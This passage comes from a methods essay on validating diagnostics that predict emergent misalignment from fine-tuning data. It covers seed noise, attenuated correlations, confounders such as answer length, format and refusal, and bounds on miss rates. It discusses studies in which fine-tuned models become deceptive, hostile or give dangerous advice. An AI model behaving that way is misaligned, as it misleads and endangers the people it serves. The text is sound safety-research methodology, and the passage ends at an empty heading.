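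The single rate explained 79% of the variation in hostility to humans but only 28% of the variation in deception. Insecure code and one dataset of wrong mathematics both had an average single rate of 0.00 across the eight models, but the insecure code shifted discrimination by 0.18 and the mathematics shifted deception by 0.31. The deception shift is smaller than it looks because the untrained models already scored between 46% and 70% on that test. At a starting rate of 60%, a shift of 0.31 is an increase of about 12 percentage points. That is still a large change for a dataset that would have looked harmless on the usual questions.

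A diagnostic validated against the single rate might therefore predict hostility but miss deception. In the running example, datasets D and E have similar rates, 20% and 24%, but D's model might mostly lie while E's mostly gives dangerous advice. If the developer's main concern is deception, the team should correlate the diagnostic with deception specifically.

Separating the outcomes also gives the team more correlations to choose from, so the team should name the behaviour that matters most before training the models, and then report the correlations for all eight behaviours.

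## Measure how much outcomes vary between training runs

Each outcome in the running example comes from one training run. If the team trained on dataset D again with a different seed, the rate of misaligned answers might be 15% or 25% instead of 20%, even though the dataset and its diagnostic score would be the same. The team can't tell how much of the pattern in its five points is real until it knows how much these rates vary by chance.

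### Seeds, answers and judges

Noise in an outcome comes mainly from the seed, the sampling of answers, and the judge. Each seed produces a somewhat different model, partly because with LoRA the seed sets the random starting values of the added matrices. A single model also gives different answers to the same question, because it normally picks each word with some randomness. The judge may score the same answer differently on a second reading, or score it wrongly every time.

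If the team trains on a dataset with s seeds and collects q answers from each trained model, the variance of the dataset's average outcome is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{s \, q}$$

σ²_seed is the variance between models trained with different seeds, and σ²_answer is the variance between answers from one model. Only the second term contains q, so more answers from the same models cannot reduce the noise from seeds.

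Suppose a dataset's rate of misaligned answers averages 20% over many seeds, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between seeds. Each answer is either misaligned or not, so the standard deviation between answers is at most √(0.2 × 0.8), or 40 points.

| Seeds | Answers per run | Total answers | Standard error of the rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 4.0 |
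| 2 | 300 | 600 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 150 | 600 | 2.6 |

Ten times as many answers barely help, and no number of answers can bring the error below 4 points with one seed.

Random errors by the judge average out over many answers, as answer noise does, but they can be large for a single score. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored the same answers 50 times, and the reliability of one score was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o-mini judged 200 items per task ten times, and the 95% intervals for the average scores were at most 0.021 wide. That is narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not models next to each other in the ranking.

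Systematic errors by the judge don't average out. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were fairly consistent with themselves but disagreed substantially with each other about what is safe. Schreiber and Goldstein found the same pattern when they checked their judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 100 answers. Its repeated scores agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.98, but its agreement with GPT-4.1-mini was only 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A judge that is equally harsh on every dataset doesn't affect the correlation, but if it is harsher on the style of answer that one dataset produces, that dataset's outcome will be wrong however many seeds and answers the team uses. The only way to detect this is to score a sample of answers with a second judge or by hand.

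### How large seed noise is

The clearest measurement comes from *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026), which trained the same image generator with 25 seeds, drew ten sets of pictures from each copy, and scored every set with a standard measure of image quality. The standard deviation was 0.44 between copies and 0.14 between sets from one copy, so retraining changed the score about three times as much as resampling did. The variation between copies almost vanished when every training run used the same seed and differed only by tiny hardware rounding errors. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) found a similar gap when adapting a model that reads images. The standard deviation was at most 5% of the average score when re-evaluating one trained model and between 12% and 43% when retraining.

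Safety outcomes vary too. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two harmless instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests the models fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds. Random variation in the answers alone would produce a range of up to 5 percentage points, on average, across five such runs, so the seed doesn't account for all 9. Fine-tuning still made every model substantially more harmful under every seed, so one run would have been enough to discover that effect, but not to compare two similar datasets.

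Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, measured seed noise too late. They were training models to reason in Greek, and built five more training sets because the first had not improved accuracy. They then retrained one configuration with three seeds and got accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or training method they had been interpreting. They calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per version to detect their largest effect reliably, and about 40 to detect one half that size. These figures are rough because they rest on a standard deviation of 4.4 points estimated from three runs. If the noise is normally distributed, the 95% interval for that standard deviation is about 2 to 28 points.

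The variation between runs may not be normally distributed, since two runs nearly agreed and the third was far below them. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that runs occasionally fail rather than scatter evenly. If so, two seeds that agree are weak evidence that a third would agree with them.

A team can't simply borrow a noise estimate from another paper, because seed noise depends on which outcome is measured. In the Greek experiment, all three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, so that outcome had practically no seed noise. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared the effects of the training seed and data compression on a speech model. The seed explained 85% of the variance in the performance gap between ethnic groups, but compression explained about 90% of the variance in the gaps for gender and age. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that scores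 for cognitive biases varied more across three seeds than scores on a general knowledge test. Models trained with some seeds showed almost no bias where others showed a lot.

In some experiments, seed noise is no larger than evaluation noise. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.3 points across three training runs on mathematics, about the same as from re-evaluating one copy of the model. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) found that seeds and the choice of test items mattered about equally, although one of its training runs failed outright.

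Training runs with similar average scores can also differ on individual questions. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied pretraining in *PolyPythias*, using ten seeds for each of five model sizes. Average accuracy was consistent across seeds, apart from two unusual runs among the 50. But the agreement between two seeds on individual answers was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An overall misalignment rate may therefore be stable while the questions that provoke misaligned answers change from run to run.

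#### Checks that miss seed noise

Redrawing the answers does not test for seed noise. When Chen and colleagues simulated redrawing them, only 2.2% of their labels for whether a failure mode had emerged changed, but the labels might be much less stable if they retrained the models. They allowed for some training variation by fine-tuning each model on six harmless datasets and counting a failure as emerged only if it rose by clearly more than it had in those runs. But each of the six runs used different data, so their spread mixes seed noise with differences between datasets. They attributed 40% of the variation in outcomes to the specific combination of model and dataset, but they ran each combination only once, so some of that 40% could be seed noise.

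*Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much the score varies over the last few checkpoints of one run, as a substitute for repeated runs that takes less compute. This may work for long runs that have levelled off. It is riskier for emergent misalignment, which according to Schreiber and Goldstein usually appears late in a short fine-tuning run. The last checkpoints may then differ because the misalignment is still growing, which doesn't show where a run with another seed would have ended up.

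Many researchers don't measure seed noise. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) cites an analysis of 85 language technology papers, 24 of which used a single fixed seed.

### Two seeds in "Overtrained, Not Misaligned"

Schreiber and Goldstein provide some of the best data on how emergent misalignment varies between seeds, with more than a million scored responses. For each seed, they trained one copy of a model on insecure code and another on secure code. Each copy completed 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. A judge scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment, and the outcome is how much worse the insecure copy scored. The table lists the six open models with a significant difference on at least one seed.

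| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 (p = 0.057) | -0.37 (p = 0.038) |

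Only the first two were significantly worse on both seeds. Of the 12 open models, five showed no significant effect on either seed, and one has a result for only one seed. The number of models that were significantly worse on both seeds depends on the exact threshold, since Llama-3.1-70B missed being the third by 0.001.

A result can be significant on one seed and not on the other even if the seed made no difference. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the p-values imply that sampling completions alone gives each result a standard error of about 1 point, so sampling noise could easily explain the gap of 0.95 between its seeds. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the standard errors are only about 0.18. The gap of 0.70 is almost three times what sampling noise would typically produce, so the seed probably did make a difference for that model.

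The repeated runs also make it possible to estimate reliability, the share of the variance in outcomes that reflects real differences between models rather than noise. In the published results, the reliability of a single run is about 0.84 across the 11 models with two seeds, but about 0.64 across the eight with fewer than 200 billion parameters. It is lower for the smaller models because they differ less from each other, while the noise is similar. Reliability therefore depends on which models the team compares as well as on the noise.

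These figures describe differences between models, but a diagnostic for datasets needs outcomes that differ reliably between datasets. Schreiber and Goldstein's second dataset, which contains reckless medical advice, suggests that these differences can be large. It produced significant misalignment in all 12 models, while insecure code did so in 7 of 23 results. A team could tell those two datasets apart with one seed, but might need many seeds to rank several versions of the insecure code.

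Schreiber and Goldstein also report that larger models became more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67. The correlation is across models, so n is 13 (the open models and GPT-4o), despite the million responses. Fisher's interval runs from 0.19 to 0.89. They acknowledge that the result depends on the models above 200 billion parameters. Among the nine smaller models, the correlation calculated from the published results is only about 0.3. When the training data was medical advice, the correlation across the 12 open models was 0.90. This helps check whether noise in the outcomes produced the first result, but it doesn't add new models.

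### How noise weakens a correlation

Random noise in the outcomes makes the points scatter more widely around the line, which lowers the correlation on average. Statisticians call this attenuation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{rel}_x \times \text{rel}_y}$$

The two reliabilities are those of the diagnostic score, x, and the outcome, y. The formula follows from the definition of a correlation as the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Noise that is independent of everything else leaves the covariance unchanged but increases the standard deviations. If only a share rel_y of the variance in outcomes is real, the total variance is 1/rel_y times the real variance, so their standard deviation is too large by a factor of 1/√rel_y. Likewise, noise in the diagnostic score makes its standard deviation too large by a factor of 1/√rel_x.

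If the true correlation is 0.9, the diagnostic has no noise, and a single run has a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation is about 0.9 × √0.5 = 0.64. In the running example, the five observed rates have a standard deviation of 9.4 percentage points, so a reliability of 0.5 would mean noise with a standard deviation of about 6.6 points. With the noise from the earlier calculation, 4.3 points, the reliability would be about 0.79.

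A team can estimate how well the diagnostic predicts the average outcome over many seeds by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability. But a developer who trains once and deploys the result gets a single outcome, noise included, so the corrected correlation overstates how well the diagnostic will predict it. If single-run reliability is 0.5, even a diagnostic that predicts the average perfectly can correlate with single runs at only 0.71.

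In a small sample, noise in the outcomes can raise the observed correlation, so a high value does not imply that the true correlation is even higher. The formula describes the average over many studies, and in any one study the noise may happen to move the points closer to the line. With five datasets and an expected correlation of 0.64, the observed correlation will still exceed 0.9 about one time in six. Studies where noise raises the correlation are also the most likely to reach significance.

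If the outcomes in the running example had a reliability of 0.5, the corrected correlation would be 0.894/0.707 = 1.26, which is impossible. Either the outcomes are more reliable than that or the observed correlation is partly luck, and the team cannot tell which with only one run per dataset.

### Seeds or datasets

Suppose the team can afford 24 training runs. It could spend them on a few datasets with many seeds each, or on many datasets with one seed each. Averaging over s seeds divides the noise variance by s, so if a single run has reliability R, the average has reliability

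$$R_s = \frac{s R}{1 + (s - 1) R}$$

With R = 0.5, this is 0.67 for two seeds and 0.86 for six. As before, the table assumes that the true correlation is 0.9 and the diagnostic has no noise. The interval is Fisher's interval when the observed correlation exactly equals the expected one, and the last column is the approximate probability of significance at the 5% level.

| Datasets | Seeds each | Expected r | 95% interval | Chance of significance |
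|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.83 | -0.64 to 1.00 | 30% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.80 | -0.02 to 0.98 | 55% |
| 8 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.17 to 0.96 | 70% |
| 12 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.28 to 0.92 | 85% |
| 24 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.31 to 0.83 | 95% |

The design with four datasets has the highest expected correlation but provides the least evidence, because four points are too few to rule out a negative relation even when their outcomes are quite precise. The design with 24 datasets has the lowest expected correlation but the best chance of showing that the diagnostic works at all, so a reader who compares validations by the size of r would rank these designs backwards. Using one seed per dataset remains the best choice for detecting an association even if single-run reliability is as low as 0.1.

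But a team that trains only once on each dataset can't estimate the noise. If it observes a correlation of 0.64, it won't know whether the diagnostic is mediocre or whether it is excellent and the outcomes are noisy. The team would need a better diagnostic in the first case, and more runs per dataset or a different training method in the second. Using twelve datasets with two seeds each would let the team tell these cases apart while giving up little evidence.

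The team can also repeat only some of the runs. For example, training on 16 datasets and repeating eight of them with a second seed also takes 24 runs. Half the average squared difference between the paired outcomes estimates the noise variance of a single run, including answer noise. Eight pairs give only a rough estimate, but it is enough to distinguish a reliability of 0.9 from one of 0.3. The 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.7 to 1.9 times the estimate. The team should choose the eight datasets before seeing any outcomes and include some it expects to be harmful and some it expects to be harmless, because a dataset that never causes misalignment has almost no seed noise to measure.

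The comparison assumes that each further dataset is an independent point and is no harder to add than another seed, but finding a new dataset takes work that changing the seed does not. If the only datasets left are variants of ones already in the study, they add less than the table implies, and repeating runs becomes relatively more useful. More seeds are also better when the question is about a particular dataset, such as whether D really is less harmful than E. For a claim that the diagnostic ranks new datasets, a few repeated runs are usually enough to measure the noise, and the remaining runs should go to more datasets.

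## Rule out simpler explanations of the correlation

Even with many datasets and several seeds, a strong correlation only shows that scores and outcomes rise together. The diagnostic may measure something subtle about the data, as the team hopes, or it may respond to a simple property that happens to go with misalignment. Statisticians call such a property a confounder. The likeliest ones for a diagnostic that uses training data are:

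| Property | Why outcomes might follow it | Why scores might follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious harmfulness | Openly harmful answers teach harmful behaviour | Violent or abusive words produce unusual activations |
| Answer length | Longer answers give the model more text to learn from | Averages and sums over a text can depend on its length |
| Format | Advice resembles the test questions more than code does | Code and conversation produce different activations |
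| Dose | More bad rows push the model harder | An average over rows rises with the share of bad ones |
| Refusal | A model that refuses less gives more harmful answers | Refusals look very different from other answers |

A confounded diagnostic can still predict harm correctly as long as the confounding property, such as answer length or the number of bad rows, correlates with harm. But the developer could then count words or bad rows instead. The predictions will also fail when that correlation no longer holds. If the diagnostic measures length, for example, a developer who shortens every answer will get a reassuring score for data that may be just as harmful.

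### Adjusting for a confounder with five points

Suppose the team in the running example notices that its more harmful datasets tend to have longer answers. The lengths are invented, like the other numbers.

| Dataset | Diagnostic score | Average answer length (words) | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 80 | 2 |
| B | 0.2 | 120 | 9 |
| C | 0.4 | 100 | 6 |
| D | 0.5 | 110 | 20 |
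| E | 0.8 | 160 | 24 |

Length correlates with the outcomes at 0.83, compared with 0.89 for the diagnostic. Spearman's correlation is 0.9 for both. Length and the diagnostic also correlate with each other at 0.83, so either could explain the other's correlation with the outcomes.

The usual remedy is a partial correlation. It removes the part of x and the part of y that a straight line on the confounder c can account for, and correlates what is left:

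$$r_{xy \cdot c} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xc} \, r_{yc}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xc}^2)(1 - r_{yc}^2)}}$$

Adjusting the diagnostic for length gives 0.66, which suggests that the diagnostic adds something. Fisher's interval works for partial correlations too, but with k covariates (the properties the team adjusts for) the standard error of z becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n - k - 3}}$$

Each covariate therefore reduces precision as much as losing a dataset would. With five datasets and one covariate, the standard error is 1, and the interval runs from -0.82 to 0.99. Adjusting length for the diagnostic instead gives 0.35, with an interval from -0.92 to 0.98. The data can't show whether the diagnostic matters, length matters, or both do.

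The formula for the confidence interval divides by zero with five points and two covariates. With three covariates, the partial correlation is exactly 1 or -1 whatever the data, because only one degree of freedom is left. Even with one covariate, the team would need 11 datasets for the confidence interval around an adjusted correlation of 0.66 to exclude zero.

More datasets don't help if the team measures the confounder badly. Suppose only obvious harmfulness affects the outcomes, and it correlates with them at 0.9. Suppose also that the diagnostic only measures harmfulness, and correlates with it at 0.95. The team adjusts for a rougher measure, such as a quick rating by a language model, which correlates with harmfulness at 0.7. If the errors are unrelated, the adjusted correlation between diagnostic and outcomes is still 0.75, however many datasets the team collects. The team would wrongly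 conclude that its diagnostic detects something beyond obvious harm.

### Refusal in the Olmo values study

A correlation over hundreds of points can also have a simpler explanation. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels studied whether training data can predict changes in a model's values. A value here is a general consideration, such as playfulness or respect for intellectual property, that affects how the model answers subjective questions. They chose Olmo-3-7B-Instruct because its developers have published the data and a copy of the model for every stage of training.

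*Where do LLM values come from*, the longer account of this work, describes the evaluation, which uses 43,960 requests that each involve a choice between two of 265 values. A judge model rates how strongly Olmo's answer favours each one, and a statistical model for pairwise contests turns the results into one score per value. Scores for safety-related values rose during supervised fine-tuning, in which Olmo imitates example answers. They fell in the next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

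To predict the changes during DPO without training, Sun and colleagues compared Olmo's activations on the two answers in each pair:

$$\text{predicted change in value } v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(a_i^{\text{chosen}} - a_i^{\text{rejected}}\right) \cdot u_v$$

Here N is the number of pairs, a is the activation on an answer, and u_v is a direction in activation space, derived from example answers, that represents the value. The result is high if the chosen answers express the value more than the rejected ones. Only the ranking matters, because every dataset might score positively on some directions. Spearman's correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.741.

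Sun and colleagues found that most of the change came from Olmo refusing fewer requests. They think their method probably just detected that, rather than forecasting many separate values. In the evaluation, the answers that best express some values are refusals. For instance, a model can show respect for intellectual property by declining to help copy something. If the model refuses less, all such values fall together.

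The longer account gives each value a refusal score, which is the share of its highest-rated example answers that are refusals. Among 12 leading models, the Claude models' value rankings had a strong positive correlation with these scores, while those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had a strong negative one.

By the partial correlation formula, if refusal were the only link between predicted and actual changes, their correlation would be the product of each one's correlation with the refusal scores. If both of those correlations were 0.86, that would be enough to produce the 0.74. In that case, the method needed only to predict whether training would make Olmo refuse more or less, and a guess would be right half the time. The 265 values would then be closer to one independent prediction than to 265.

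#### An evaluation without refusals

To reduce this problem, the follow-up work included a second evaluation with requests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not refuse and example answers that contained no refusals. The actual value changes still correlated with the refusal scores from the first evaluation, although less strongly. A more general tendency towards caution seems to link these values even when the answers contain no refusals. Removing a confounder from the test questions therefore doesn't necessarily remove it from the model's behaviour.

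The follow-up also tested the method on more models and datasets and found mostly positive correlations between predicted and actual changes. Sometimes the predictions matched the changes better than the refusal scores did, so the predictions must have contained other information. The refusal scores are also a demanding comparison. Unlike the method, they can't be used to predict whether refusals will rise or fall, because they are fixed.

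#### The comparison with text embeddings

Another comparison used text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model produces to represent a text's meaning. They require no access to the model being trained, so they are a natural baseline for any method that uses activations. *Where do LLM values come from* found that embeddings did better than activations for supervised fine-tuning but worse for DPO. The advantage of activations was clearest on a dataset of buggy code. Training on it lowered some safety-related values. The embeddings failed to predict this because the text was only about harmless programming tasks, while the activations gave a moderate correlation.

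Despite these successes, the follow-up calls its results somewhat inconclusive and says its approximations are probably too simple. The method failed on several training runs. In one, the chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones but less safe than what Olmo would have written, so training made the model less safe, although the method had predicted the opposite. The method also only ranks the changes, and it did not predict that some datasets would make a model openly misaligned.

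A diagnostic looks more impressive when it is compared with a weak baseline. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* used similar methods to predict how training a model on one value changes its adherence to others. The best activation method reached a correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.05 for embeddings of a short description of each value. But the same embedding model did much better when given examples of behaviour that supported or opposed the value. Activations were still significantly better, but a reader who saw only the weaker baseline would overestimate how much of the result depends on access to the model's internals.

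### Length and format can change the outcome

Superficial properties of the training data can also change the outcome itself. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round made the model misaligned. About 40 safe examples were enough to reverse most of the misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. It looked as if a little safe data could both reverse misalignment and prevent it from returning.

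Then Rao and colleagues noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they rewrote the safe answers to a similar length, the second round of risky advice did misalign the model again. They conclude that the apparently rapid realignment was largely an effect of length. The experiment used only one starting model, so length may matter less for other models. But a team that compared these safe and risky datasets without checking their lengths would have attributed the entire difference to their content.

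Format can affect misalignment as much as content does. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote conversations containing bad medical advice or unpopular aesthetic preferences as programming tasks, and rewrote insecure code as advice. The content stayed the same, but changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. The advice format produced more misalignment than the code format.

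Many studies of emergent misalignment use the same few datasets, typically medical, financial and sports advice plus insecure code. A diagnostic that gives the three advice datasets high scores and the code dataset a low one will correlate well with the outcomes, even if it only distinguishes conversation from code.

Li and colleagues also looked for confounders in their own predictor, which concerns questions rather than datasets. They measured how far each test question lies from the average of the training data in the untrained model's activations. Closer questions drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average Spearman correlation of -0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. (They averaged the questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer, both of which tend to strengthen a correlation.)

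The open-endedness of a question could confound the correlation, because a request for advice leaves more room for a harmful answer than a request for a translation. For the three advice datasets, open-ended questions were closer to the training data, so open-endedness could explain part of the correlation. For insecure code, they were not closer, but distance from the training data still predicted harmful answers, so open-endedness does not explain the correlation there.

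They found a stranger confounder when they measured distance in a straight line instead of by angle. For Gemma 3 trained on insecure code, straight-line distance correlated at 0.99 with the overall size of the activations, and its relation with harmful answers had the opposite sign. Someone reading the text would not find this confounder, because it comes from the model's activations.

### Misalignment after harmless fine-tuning

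Fine-tuning can produce some misaligned answers even when the data contain nothing harmful. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two such datasets. One has 5,000 conversations that express unpopular tastes in art, music and similar subjects. The other has 200 ordinary, correct answers that mention excrement, such as facts about manure. After training on the first dataset, 5.88% of the coherent answers (54 of 918) were misaligned, and after training on the second, 4.52% (47 of 1,039) were. They compare these rates with the 4.01% that another study found after training on deliberately misaligned code.

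It is unclear how much of this the fine-tuning caused, because Gupta and colleagues give no rate for the model before fine-tuning. The rate for the first dataset also ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which of two judges they used and whether they counted a score exactly on a cutoff.

In the running example, datasets A, B and C have rates of 2%, 9% and 6%. If harmless data could produce similar rates in the same model, only D and E would show clear misalignment, and the order of the other three might be unrelated to how harmful they are. The correlation would then come mainly from the difference between two harmful datasets and three ordinary ones.

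The team can find out by fine-tuning the same model on benign control datasets. The best controls have the same questions as the suspect dataset but good answers. Domingues and colleagues built such controls for 12 of their 13 datasets and found almost no increase in misbehaviour after training on them. This is compatible with the results of Gupta and colleagues, whose innocuous datasets are deliberately odd, whereas the matched controls contain normal answers. Domingues and colleagues also measured changes from the starting model rather than final rates. Together, the results suggest that a team should include both ordinary controls and unusual but harmless ones.

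Fine-tuning can also make a model less capable, which may look like misalignment if the model starts giving wrong answers. Of the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested, Ministral-3-14B had the largest increase in misbehaviour, and its scores on capability tests fell by 6.7 percentage points. They acknowledge that lost capability may explain part of the increase. Gemma-3-4B's scores fell nearly as much, by 5.9 points, but its misbehaviour increased less than half as much, so lost capability can't be the whole explanation.

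Benign controls show what rate to expect without harmful data, but the team shouldn't add them to the plot as extra points. They would probably have low scores and low outcomes, so they would raise the correlation without testing whether the diagnostic can rank suspect datasets.

### Baselines, matching and deliberate changes

The easiest check is to score a trivial baseline on the same points, which needs no new training because the outcomes already exist. For the five datasets, baselines could include average answer length, the share of rows that a content filter flags, and a language model's rating of how harmful the data look. If one of these does as well as the diagnostic, the correlation is no evidence that the diagnostic measures anything subtler. If the diagnostic does only slightly better, as with 0.89 against 0.83, the difference isn't meaningful with just five points.

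Chen and colleagues compared their forecaster with seven simple baselines on the same test cases. A failure emerged in only about 22% of the cases, so always predicting "no" would be right about 78% of the time. They therefore also report accuracy on a balanced set of cases, where a constant answer gets 50% and their forecaster got 69.7%.

The team should choose its baselines in advance, for the same reason it should choose the diagnostic's settings in advance. A critic who tries 20 unrelated properties of five datasets has a better than even chance of finding one that correlates, positively or negatively, with the outcomes as strongly as the diagnostic does, even if none of them matters.

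A stronger check is to match the datasets on the suspected property. If all five have the same average length, length cannot explain the correlation, and the team doesn't need to use any of its few degrees of freedom to adjust for it. The share of bad data could also explain the correlation. Chen and colleagues mixed bad examples into two public datasets at 10%, 25% and 50%, which shows whether a forecaster responds to the amount of bad data when the source stays the same. But a tool that only counted bad rows would also do well on that test. To check whether a tool detects more than the amount, the team should compare datasets with equal shares of different kinds of bad rows.

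The most informative check is to change one property deliberately and leave everything else alone. The team could rewrite the answers in dataset B to be as long as those in E, recompute the score, and train on the new version. The result has four possible readings:

| | Outcome stays the same | Outcome changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Score stays the same** | Length does not explain the correlation | Length matters, and the diagnostic misses it |
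| **Score changes** | The diagnostic responds to length when it should not | Length matters, and the diagnostic may capture its effect |

The team can recompute the score first, since that takes little compute and no training. If lengthening the answers moves dataset B's score most of the way to E's, the diagnostic is sensitive to length.

Measuring the outcome still requires a new training run, because a plausible link between data and behaviour often turns out not to be causal. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee removed the training examples that seemed responsible for various behaviours of Olmo, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. Retraining without those examples made little difference to most of these behaviours.

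It is hard to change only one property. Rewriting advice as code can also change its length and make the harm less obvious, and shortening an answer may remove the warnings that made it safe. The team should therefore measure the other suspected properties before and after each change. It should also run each version with more than one seed, since the change in outcome may be no larger than the noise between runs.

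## Judge whether the diagnostic can decide if a model is trained

Even if the diagnostic has passed every check so far, a developer can't base a decision on r alone, because r only measures the diagnostic's errors relative to the spread of the outcomes. The spread around the line is √(1 - r²) times the total spread, so a true correlation of 0.9 still leaves 44% of it. Whether errors of that size are tolerable depends on how much misalignment the developer can accept and how bad a mistake would be.

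### Forecast one new dataset

In the running example, the best-fitting line has a slope of 9.20/0.30 = 30.67. It passes through the averages, so it crosses the vertical axis at 12.2 - 30.67 × 0.4 = -0.07.

| Dataset | Score | Rate on the line (%) | Actual rate (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 3.0 | 2 | -1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 6.1 | 9 | +2.9 |
| C | 0.4 | 12.2 | 6 | -6.2 |
| D | 0.5 | 15.3 | 20 | +4.7 |
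| E | 0.8 | 24.5 | 24 | -0.5 |

The squared errors add up to 70.7. Fitting a line uses two of the five degrees of freedom, so the standard deviation around the line is √(70.7/3), or about 4.9 percentage points.

Now a new dataset scores 0.5, and the developer will accept at most 5% misaligned answers. The line forecasts 15.3%. A prediction interval gives the range for a single new outcome, and Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* has the formula:

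$$\hat{y} \pm t \times s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_{\text{new}} - \bar{x})^2}{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2}}$$

Here s is the standard deviation around the line. Under the root, the 1 is for the new dataset's own scatter, 1/n for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. The multiplier t is 3.18 with three degrees of freedom, instead of the usual 1.96, because five points also give a poor estimate of s. The result is

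$$15.3 \pm 3.18 \times 4.85 \times \sqrt{1 + 0.2 + 0.033} = 15.3 \pm 17.2$$

The interval runs from -2% to 32%, so the new dataset could be harmless, or it could be worse than any of the five. The interval includes impossible negative rates because a straight line with even scatter is only a rough model near zero.

No other score in the study would show whether a dataset is above or below 5% either. The interval includes 5% at every score from 0 to 0.86, and the highest score among the five datasets is 0.8. Even at a score of 0, the upper end is 20%. A dataset that scores 0.1, like dataset A, has a forecast of 3% but, under the same assumptions, about a 38% chance of exceeding 5%.

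More datasets would narrow the interval, but there is a limit. If the team knew the line and the scatter exactly, and the scatter was 4.9 points, the interval at 0.5 would still run from about 6% to 25%. The team could then reject this dataset, but couldn't determine how harmful it is.

### Bound the miss rate

A developer may only need to decide whether to train on a dataset, without predicting its exact rate. The line reaches 5% at a score of 0.165, so the developer could accept datasets that score below that cutoff and reject the rest. This rule sorts all five datasets correctly. It accepts dataset A, the only one with a rate below 5%, and rejects all four harmful datasets.

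Let m be the miss rate, the share of harmful datasets that the diagnostic passes. The chance of seeing no misses among k independent harmful datasets is (1 - m)^k. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$m_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

| Harmful datasets tested, none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
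| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

So the running example is compatible with a diagnostic that passes half of all harmful datasets. The 53% bound is itself somewhat too low, because the team set the cutoff using the same datasets. Harmless datasets don't count towards k, but they are used to bound the false alarm rate. The example has only one, so that bound is 95%.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a shortcut for the same calculation. After n operations without complications, the upper limit on the complication rate is about 3/n. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to -3, but the paper gives it only for more than 30 cases. With five cases, it would give 60% instead of 45%.

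The 45% upper bound is not a best estimate of the miss rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper bound to be cautious can lead to worse decisions later. For example, a developer who treated 45% as the diagnostic's miss rate might keep using a content filter known to miss 30%, even if the diagnostic was probably better. There is no neutral estimate either, because the result depends on the starting assumption. After no misses in five, the common assumption that all miss rates are equally likely gives an average of 14%, and the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 8%. The paper recommends using all available information openly. For a diagnostic, this includes how similar scores have performed and how easy the harmful test datasets were to recognise. If those datasets were all openly violent, the bound is little guide to how often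 the diagnostic misses subtler ones.

### Allow for base rates

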